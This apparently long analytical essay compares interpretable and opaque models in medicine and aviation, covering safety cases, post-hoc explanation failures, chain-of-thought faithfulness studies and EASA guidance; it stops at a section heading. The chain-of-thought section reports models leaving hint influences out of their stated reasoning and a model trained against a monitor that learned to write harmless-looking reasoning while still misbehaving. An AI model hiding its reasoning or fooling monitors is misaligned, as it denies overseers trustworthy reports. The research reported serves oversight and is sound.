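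A good simple model can be hard to find, even when one probably exists. One approach is to search for the model that minimises error rate plus λ times size, where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact solution can be extremely slow, but Rudin reports that a program called CORELS did it in under a minute for data on reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Its three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

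A simple model may even do better in practice than the comparison suggests, because staff have fewer entries to mistype. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by studying the results to find and correct errors in the data, which was easier with models they could understand.

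The tolerance ε needs more careful treatment in safety-critical work than it gets in the theory. A tolerance of one percentage point allows 1,000 extra errors in every 100,000 patients. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) also points out that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about individual cases. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate interpretable one may therefore make the same number of mistakes, but with different patients.

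### Direct comparisons

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained three opaque and four interpretable types of model on two public datasets. In both tasks, the most accurate opaque model beat the most accurate interpretable one by less than one percentage point. The first task used 1,044 records of Portuguese school students to predict who would fail. The second used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know where to go.

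But assessors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so they care most about the quarter that the model ranks highest. Among those houses, the best opaque model was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable one 78%. In the school task, both scored 77% on the same measure. A hospital with few intensive-care beds should likewise compare models on the patients they rank highest, because models with equal overall accuracy can differ substantially on those patients.

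Bell and colleagues also tested whether interpretable models are easier to understand, as the supposed trade-off assumes. They asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important input. People did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. With the decision tree, they often chose an input from the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions told them which inputs mattered most.

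The researchers conclude that an opaque model may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the opaque model they showed people was a random forest that scored 78% on the top quarter of houses, the same as the decision tree. They did not test how well people understood the model that scored 85%. Predicting a model's output is also different from catching its mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the output were among the worst at catching mistakes.

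Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data (data in rows and columns). An interpretable model may still perform worse on a particular dataset, but a developer can't assume that it will.

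Simpler types of model seem to lose more accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules, though the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had found much earlier that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may be enough for marketing, but the missing few per cent could matter a great deal in a cancer clinic.

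Developers also have to choose the right interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, additive models and a method that searches for mathematical formulas usually did best. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would do best on it. A developer who tries one interpretable model and finds it less accurate therefore hasn't shown that interpretability reduces performance. Trying several takes time, though, and some of the methods that produce the simplest models were much slower to train.

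Opaque models have since improved. Caruana and Bell compared their interpretable models with methods such as boosted trees, which were then among the strongest for tabular data. Newer "foundation models" for tables, pretrained on many other datasets, now beat those methods. In a 2026 benchmark by the industry analyst AIMultiple, three of these models averaged an AUROC of 0.996 on large numerical datasets, compared with 0.970 for a leading boosted-tree program. On medium-sized datasets that mixed numbers and categories, the best new model scored 0.855 and the best older one 0.834. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken likewise say in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2026) that additive designs often predict less well than more complex networks. The performance gap for tabular data may therefore be wider now than Kruschel's results suggest, though confirming this would require repeating the comparison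 with the new models.

### Images, language and weather

All these comparisons used tables whose columns, such as age or floor area, already meant something to a person. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, so a model has to combine thousands of pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and nobody knows how to write that process as a short formula. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

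She argues that developers can still make such networks partly interpretable. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's. These comparisons determine the result, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a radiologist could see that a shadow had matched a known tumour without knowing whether the match depended on the shadow's shape or the brightness of the film.

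The gap is even wider for tasks that involve language. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* of the company's system MAI-DxO, which works through simulated medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft compared its system with physicians and not with an interpretable model, so these figures don't directly measure how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability. But a weighted sum or a short list of rules can't hold a conversation about a patient's symptoms, so a hospital that allowed only such models couldn't use a system like MAI-DxO.

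Weather forecasting is a similar case. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day could give a coastal town time to evacuate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) found that the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30% five days ahead.

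Engineers can sometimes combine opaque and explainable models in one system. The diversion assistant could take its wind forecast from an opaque weather model and rank the airports with a formula that the crew can check. The pilots wouldn't know why the weather model predicted a strong crosswind at Geneva, but they could compare the forecast with the airport's latest report and see exactly how the forecast affected the ranking.

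### Can proven accuracy justify an opaque tool?

Forecasters can check a hurricane model's accuracy within days by comparing the storm's path with the prediction. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a good enough record of accuracy can justify using a tool that nobody understands. He says medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because careful studies and long experience show that the drugs work.

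London adds that convincing explanations of why a treatment should work have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. An interpretable model can create the same false confidence because it shows correlations in the data, which people may mistake for causes. He thinks regulators should ask for rigorous evidence that a tool is accurate and reliable for a specific use. If an opaque tool passes that test and an interpretable one makes more mistakes, insisting on the interpretable one means that some patients get worse care.

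The pneumonia project is the obvious counterexample, since the neural network was the most accurate model and could have killed people. London replies that the researchers had measured how well it predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if hospitals used it to decide whom to admit. Only a trial of that use could show whether it was safe. But the researchers were considering such a trial when they rejected the network. Patients with asthma would have borne the risk, and if there were few of them, their deaths might hardly have changed the average result. An interpretable model let the doctors find the problem before anyone was hurt.

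A tool's accuracy can also change after the trial. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a clue can improve accuracy in one hospital and disappear in another that labels its images differently. New hospital equipment doesn't change an aspirin tablet, but it may substantially reduce a model's accuracy. If the developer releases a new version, the old trial provides little evidence of how well that version works.

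Interpretable models can also fail when conditions change, but an inspector can see which inputs the model relies on and ask beforehand whether they will mean the same thing in the new hospital. With an opaque model, the hospital has to find the problem by testing, as Michigan did with the Epic sepsis model.

London's argument is therefore most convincing where people soon find out whether the tool was right and keep checking it, as they do with hurricane forecasts. It is less convincing where the tool's advice changes the outcome. If a hospital treats every patient a model rates as high-risk and most of them survive, nobody can easily tell whether the treatment saved them or the model was wrong.

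### Errors that remain after people have checked

Comparing models by accuracy alone leaves out the person who reviews the advice. A simple formula includes both:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that people catch and correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that people wrongly override. The first part of the formula is the errors that people don't correct, and the second part is the errors they add by overriding correct outputs.

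The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. In each case, people override 1% of correct outputs.

| System | Model's error (e) | Errors caught (d) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 4% | 10% | 4.56% |
| Interpretable model, clear display | 5% | 40% | 3.95% |
| Interpretable model, overloaded display | 5% | 10% | 5.45% |

In 10,000 cases, the interpretable model would leave 395 errors and the opaque one 456, even though the interpretable model initially makes 100 more. If the interpretable model's display is so crowded that people catch only 10% of its errors, its total rises to 545. With these figures, it is the better choice only if people catch more than about 28% of its errors.

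The explainable model can also lose its advantage if people become too suspicious of it. Suppose they still catch 40% of its errors but wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs because they can now see reasons to argue with. The final error rate would be 4.9%, which is worse than the opaque model's.

A high catch rate doesn't require an interpretable model. If the opaque model had a display that helped people catch 40% of its errors, for example by warning them about unusual cases, the final error would be 3.36%, the lowest of all. The experiments with heat maps and mazes suggest that d depends heavily on whether people can check the particular claim they are shown, and an interpretable model doesn't ensure that they can.

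The formula counts all errors equally, so a developer would still need to know which ones people miss. Catching 40% of errors helps little if those errors are harmless. Developers also have to measure e in conditions like those in which the system will work. The pneumonia network's measured error would have looked low, because the test counted the asthma pattern as a success.

Some systems have no reviewer. When a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian, nobody has time to approve or reject the decision, so d and f are both zero and the final error is e. An interpretable model can then reduce errors only if engineers use it to find and fix faults before the car goes on the road.

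## Can an explanation count as evidence that a system is safe?

Before a hospital uses an opaque model, the developers have to convince a regulator or the hospital's managers that it is safe enough. Test results are usually the main evidence, but the developers can also include explanations in the safety case, for example to show that the model relies on the same signs as a good clinician. An explanation supports that claim only if it is faithful to how the model works, and faithfulness has proved hard to check.

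### A safety case for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) builds part of a safety case for a machine learning model. Like the two networks McDermid and colleagues compared, the model predicts whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. If clinicians remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient remains uncomfortable and at risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the prediction be timely.

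Jia and colleagues first compared six models. A convolutional neural network reached an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. This gap is much larger than in most published comparisons of opaque and interpretable models. However, they did not try an additive model, and their random forest scored only 0.748, less than the single tree, so some of the alternatives might have done better with more tuning. They would prefer an interpretable model if it performed about as well, but none did, so they chose the network and examined it with three post-hoc methods.

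The researchers used the first method to check the training data. Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. If clinicians had taken it out too early, a model trained on these patients might learn to make the same mistake. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and the two differed only slightly in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. This patient should have stayed on the ventilator, but the network trained with the failed removals predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

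To see which training examples were responsible, they could have deleted each one in turn and retrained the network, but this would have taken far too long. An influence function estimates the effect instead. For a training example z and a test case t, it is

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, ∇L describes how the loss changes with the network's parameters, and H describes how the total loss curves around the trained network. A positive result means that giving z slightly more weight in training would make the prediction for t worse. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients with failed removals. Among the most influential patients with failed removals, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers left the whole group out. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision, but the accuracy figures alone gave the researchers no reason to examine the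 group.

The second method, DeepLIFT, is a form of feature attribution. It compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, and traces the difference back to the patient's data. The highest average scores across the dataset went to the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. This ranking matched clinicians' expectations and much of a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

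The third method was a search for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's record that reverse the network's prediction. For a 78-year-old woman, the network's output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A program found three counterfactuals that brought the output below 0.5. Two changed five of the 25 inputs, and the other changed nine. Jia and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, because an error in one or two measurements would apparently not reverse the prediction. They add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust. Finding three counterfactuals also doesn't prove that no smaller change would reverse the prediction.

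The safety argument breaks the main claim, that the model meets its safety requirement, into smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | Left for later |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUROC of six types of model |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence scores; other training choices still need support |
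| The software is correct and reliable | Left for later |
| The model performs well | AUROC |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT ranking, medical literature and clinicians' opinions |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient; more patients needed |

The counterfactuals also suggest that the network may be picking up on clinicians' decisions, as Epic's sepsis model apparently did. All three changed the ventilator's mode and added a successful breathing trial, in which staff check whether the patient can breathe without much help. Clinicians usually run this trial when they already think the patient may be ready to come off the ventilator. Comparing the DeepLIFT ranking with a checklist wouldn't reveal this problem, because clinicians use such checklists to make the decisions that the network learned to predict. Developers could test for it by measuring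 the AUROC only on predictions made before anyone ordered a trial.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. An explanation describes what a model does, and clinicians still have to judge whether that is acceptable. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, and two evaluations of the same methods can produce different results. A full safety case would need other evidence, such as checks of the program code, measurements of how much of the network the tests exercise, and often a clinical trial. Developers must also regenerate the explanations whenever they update the model.

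### How a post-hoc explanation can be wrong

The claim that the ventilator model relies on valid factors depends on the DeepLIFT scores being faithful. Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT because it copes with two known weaknesses of simpler methods, but this doesn't show that its scores are right for their network. They also chose the lowest value of every measurement in the data as the reference input, and another reference could have produced a different ranking.

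Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" in some cases. If an explanation always matched the model, a hospital could use the explanation instead.

Suppose a model raises a sepsis alert only when a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure. Let f and b be 1 when each sign is present and 0 when it is absent, so that the model's output is f × b. A method such as LIME explains the model by fitting a weighted sum to its outputs. If all four combinations of f and b count equally, the best fit is

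0.5f + 0.5b − 0.25

According to this formula, a fever raises the output by 0.5 whatever the patient's blood pressure. In the real model, a fever makes no difference when blood pressure is normal but determines the result when it is low. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient, which changes the numbers, but no weighted sum can reproduce a rule that requires both signs. The explanation identifies the right inputs but gives a clinician the wrong idea of what would happen if the fever went down.

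LIME has another weakness, because many of its altered copies contain combinations of values that no real person has. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a classifier that could tell real records from altered copies, and it judged real people by their race but used a harmless input for the copies. LIME and a method based on Shapley values relied mostly on the copies, so they could attribute the decisions to the harmless input and miss the racist rule.

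This deception was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead honest developers. But a certifier can't assume every developer is honest. Comparing the classifier's real decisions for people of different races would have exposed the rule without any explanation.

### Tests of heat maps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two simple tests of heat maps that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the first, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. In the second, they train the network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a tumour may carry the label "healthy". The map should change substantially in both tests. If it doesn't, it can't be showing what the network has learned. Two established methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first test. Their maps could look convincing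 because they followed the outlines of the picture, which stay the same whatever the network has learned.

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Other tests hide the highlighted pixels and measure how much the prediction changes. Hooker and colleagues removed these pixels from both the training and test pictures and retrained the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that several methods did little better in this test than a random ranking of pixels. It also notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the hidden patches and what replaces them. For example, a grey square over a lesion produces a picture unlike any the network has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone.

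Researchers still use Adebayo's first test but now disagree about how to score it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one common similarity score because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that the score can stay misleadingly high. Some of the picture's structure survives in a randomised network, so the maps from the trained and randomised networks can look alike even when the method responds to the weights.

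Two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same map. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test on a medical image classifier in which the maps before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical, so the method fails by that measure. But the most important tenth of the image in each map overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce, which counts as a pass. A developer could therefore make the same method look good or bad by reporting only one measure. Under European aviation guidance, developers should ensure that their explanations are valid, but a certifier would need to know which test they used and why.

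### When language models explain themselves

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers (chain of thought). This often improves the answer, and the text looks like a record of how the model reached it. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that use the technique. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The share was higher in medicine (40%, or 14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (38%, or 14 of 37).

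Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's stated reasoning plainly did not match how it reached its answer. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of memorised table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

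Tracing a model's internal activity is slow, so most experiments use hints instead. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

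Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions from a medical exam with a blunt hint naming a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The table shows how often models mentioned the hint in these experiments and in an earlier one by Chen and colleagues that Young set out to extend:

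| Model | Experiment | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues (2025) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues (2025) | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Afolabi and colleagues | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Afolabi and colleagues | Almost never |
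| Gemini Pro 2.5 | Afolabi and colleagues | Almost never |

These rates depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one experiment and 74.8% in another. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young scored the same cases with a different automatic method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The models in Afolabi's study are also more than a year old. But a safety case needs reasoning that reliably includes the factors that influenced a decision, and none of these models came close to that.

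Disclosing the hint didn't prevent errors either. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of cases but chose the wrong option 80% of the time. In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. A clinician who learned that the model had relied on the letter could at least check it.

Whether she would learn this may depend on which part of the text she sees. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 similar cases and finds that in 55.4% the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The questions asked for a single choice, so there was little reason for the answers to include anything else. Even so, an investigator with the full reasoning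 would often find an influence that the person relying on the answer never saw. Hospitals that use such models should therefore keep the full reasoning.

Another kind of experiment removes the stated reasons to see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical facts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted these facts from the question one at a time, and only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible reasons.

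The answer may stay the same when one fact is deleted because the other facts are sufficient, even if the model used all of them. A patient with five signs of pneumonia still has four when one is deleted, and a good doctor would make the same diagnosis. Wrong answers may be easier to change because they are less secure. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing a single step of reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and they acknowledge that this is a lower limit on how much the steps matter. Deleting several facts together would be a fairer test.

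Some evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young, by contrast, found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, so larger models may be better at one kind of explanation but not at another.

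Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring. On hard problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, and a person or program reading them can sometimes catch misconduct. This works only if developers train the model carefully. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is safe.

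Reading the model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that describe this activity in terms people can read. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had trained the model to behave unusually.

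### Validation or explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that it is a "false hope" to expect explanations of single decisions to reassure clinicians or patients. A clinician who has to guess why a heat map highlights an area is likely to assume that the model saw what she would have seen there. They advised hospitals to rely on thorough tests on patients from the original hospital and from others, and not to require models to be explainable. They still thought explanations could help developers and auditors study a model as a whole.

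The later experiments with heat maps and planted hints mostly support them on single decisions. But no validation study can cover every condition. The ventilator model has 25 inputs. Even if each could only be low, normal or high, there would be 3²⁵ combinations, or about 847 billion. Most would never occur in a real patient, but even a large hospital sees only a tiny fraction of those that could. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by counting. If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without one, and the result would hold only for similar patients.

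Explanations can help developers choose test cases that an accuracy figure wouldn't point to. Jia and colleagues note that a safety case is weaker if the tests don't exercise significant parts of a model. For the ventilator model, the counterfactuals suggest testing it on patients who have not yet had a breathing trial, and the DeepLIFT ranking suggests testing it at a hospital that uses different ventilator modes.

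An explanation can suggest an experiment that then provides the evidence, as in an example from Karvonen and colleagues. The model Gemma-3-27B kept misstating the range of a short piece of code that generates random numbers. An AI investigator proposed that the names of two settings, "max" and "min", might be causing the errors. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30.

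An unfaithful explanation does less harm when developers use it only to decide what to test. If it points to a fault that isn't there, they lose some time. It is more dangerous when the explanation leaves out a real fault, because developers won't think to test for it. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If a heat map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, developers can cover the label and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the map highlights only the lung, they still have to test for other faults.

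To support a safety case's claim that the ventilator model ignores ethnicity, developers could change the recorded ethnicity of every patient and count how many predictions change. They would also need to compare error rates between ethnic groups, because other inputs can stand in for ethnicity. Both results would be more convincing than a DeepLIFT score close to zero for ethnicity.

### Does anyone understand the safety case?

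Every added explanation or test makes the safety case longer, and software can now write much of it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that assurance could turn into producing documents that nobody properly understands. He argues that a safety case exists to demonstrate and communicate understanding. Drawing on the UK nuclear regulator's principles, he says the people who approve a system should understand its risks well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility for it.

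Automation can make a safety case more consistent and quicker to produce, but it can also make reviewers understand the system less well. People tend to think they understand a complicated thing until they have to explain it step by step. A reviewer who reads 400 fluent pages about the ventilator model may feel well informed and still not know that its developers left out patients whose breathing tubes had to be put back in.

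Adding detail to an explanation does not necessarily improve it. Bloomfield borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that a simplified account can improve understanding because it leaves things out. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because an explanation can be inaccurate in places and still be useful, like the simplified models engineers routinely use. But engineers usually know roughly where such a model stops being reliable, for example that a formula holds only at low speeds, while often nobody knows where a post-hoc explanation of a neural network is wrong.

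Bloomfield proposes two additions to current practice. An "Understanding Basis" would explain why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision, including the assumptions behind it and the remaining doubts. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", each person involved would explain what they understand and why they think it is enough, so that others could challenge them. He also suggests giving reviewers plausible but flawed material to see whether they notice the flaws, and asking them to defend the case without help from software.

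Bloomfield has not yet tried the proposal on real safety cases. It could easily produce two more documents that people fill in without much thought or have a language model write. The tests of reviewers are more promising because they are harder to fake. Before a manager approves the ventilator model, an assessor could ask her which patients the developers left out of the training data, what the network relies on most, and what result would make her withdraw it. If she can't answer, she isn't ready to approve it, however long the safety case is.

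## How does European aviation guidance set the amount of explanation?

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks developers to work out who needs an explanation, what that person will do with it and how much time she will have, and to design the explanation accordingly. It does not prescribe one amount for every system. EASA builds its guidance around the difference between someone like a pilot choosing where to land, who may have only seconds, and someone like a hospital manager, who can take days to learn what a ventilator model relies on before she approves it.

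EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. It sets numbered objectives for "applicants", the organisations that seek approval for a system, often with a suggested way of meeting them. Issue 2 applies only to models that stop learning before approval, which excludes any that would keep learning in service.

### Two kinds of explainability

EASA's definition of explainability requires information to be reliable, relevant, suitably detailed, and given at the right time. A complete and accurate explanation therefore does not meet the definition if it is too long for the person reading it or arrives after they have had to act.

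EASA then divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities that certify it, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who examine what it did. They want a very detailed view of the model's inner workings so they can find its limits, detect bias and explain poor performance under particular conditions. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions well enough to work with it.

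The kind of explanation a person needs depends on her task, not her job title. A maintenance engineer needs the detailed view when she investigates why a cockpit system failed, but she is an end user when an AI tool helps her inspect an engine.

For the detailed kind of explanation, developers should identify everyone other than end users who will need it, describe their expertise, and choose methods that suit their needs (objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03). At a minimum, the explanations should show how inputs lead to outputs, reveal any bias left in the model, and support the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. Post-hoc methods can't establish that claim by themselves, and EASA doesn't rely on explanations alone. It says explainability is impractical without "learning assurance", the evidence that a model performs as intended, which depends heavily on the quality of the model's data and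 training.

### How the need changes with the AI's authority

The amount of explanation that end users need depends largely on how they and the system divide authority. EASA describes six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | EASA's example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive or analyse, without changing how she works | A display that detects nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
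| 1B | Helps a person decide | An assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to use the AI's results in her decision |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned to it in advance | Automatic configuration of an aircraft for its approach | Feedback on what the AI has decided or done, and explanations that help her cooperate with it |
| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and can swap tasks with her in real time | A virtual co-pilot on a single-pilot flight | Explanations that let the two plan and negotiate |
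| 3A | Operates independently, though a person can override it | Drones, several of which one person manages from the ground | Enough to override the AI when necessary |
| 3B | Operates with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

These levels don't depend on how complicated the model is. A large neural network that highlights nearby aircraft belongs to Level 1A and needs no special explanation, while a small, readable model that ranks airports belongs to Level 1B and needs one. Leaving the highlighting unexplained makes sense when the pilot can check it by looking out of the window. In cloud she can't, so she has to rely on the display much more, but it stays at Level 1A.

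EASA expects engineers and certifiers to need explanations at every level. It expects the amount they need to depend on how much damage a failure would do, which the levels don't measure. A fully autonomous flight has no pilot to explain decisions to, but the engineers' task is harder because they have to find more of the faults before the aircraft flies, since nobody on board can notice a bad decision.

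At Level 2B, EASA expects the system to flag problems with the user's decisions as well as explain its own. In a complex situation, it should recognise when the user's plan is worse than an alternative, propose the alternative and make the reasons available. The user can reject the proposal. In a time-critical situation, it should also detect poor decisions by the user and raise an alert (HF-07, one of EASA's human-factors objectives). Explaining the alert is difficult because a pilot who is already fixed on one plan has to understand quickly why it is wrong. EASA advises that the system communicate in a way that suits the situation and leaves enough time to act.

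Level 3A may be the hardest to design for. The person on the ground doesn't watch each drone continuously, so she may not know what a drone has been doing when she has to step in. She needs more background than a pilot who has followed the whole flight, but may not have more time to read it. Issue 2 mentions the need for an "appropriate level" of explanation here but sets no objectives for Level 3 systems.

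### Relevance and detail

For Levels 1B and 2, developers should decide separately what explanation each of the system's outputs needs (EXP-10). For example, a system that helps pilots choose a diversion airport might only need to note whether its fuel estimate includes the final reserve, but it needs to give reasons for its choice of airport.

EASA also says the explanation should be relevant, meaning that the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). A sentence that makes a pilot comfortable with a recommendation doesn't meet this standard unless it also helps her judge whether the recommendation is right.

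EASA gives examples of what an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- its usual reasoning, such as the steps it took or the weight it gave each factor
- the facts about the situation that it analysed
- any trade-off it made between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Developers don't have to show all of these, and a pilot in an emergency could not use them all. The weights are probably the least useful to her, since seeing them didn't help people in the apartment experiments catch the model's mistakes. The facts and sources are easier to check against what she already knows. EASA gives the example of two pilots using different weather sources, which may not give the same values or be equally reliable. The pilots can only agree on a plan if they know which source each is using.

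EASA says developers should set the amount of detail in an explanation, which it calls the "level of abstraction", according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust people place in the system (EXP-13). A novice may need detailed information to follow a proposal that an experienced user would understand at once. The explanation should be concise when time is short and can be fuller when workload is low.

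According to EASA, a detailed explanation may give the user the best possible understanding, but it takes mental effort to process and may slow her down in a critical situation, while a very short one may leave her without enough understanding to work with the system. EASA expects designers to choose the level of detail in advance by weighing the operational need against the effort of processing the information.

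Designers can make the amount of explanation adjustable (EXP-14). The designer can choose a default, users can set the level beforehand, or the system can adjust it to the situation within limits the designer sets. Automatic adjustment could suit the diversion assistant, because a crew dealing with a failed engine shouldn't have to change settings.

### The diversion assistant in training and in flight

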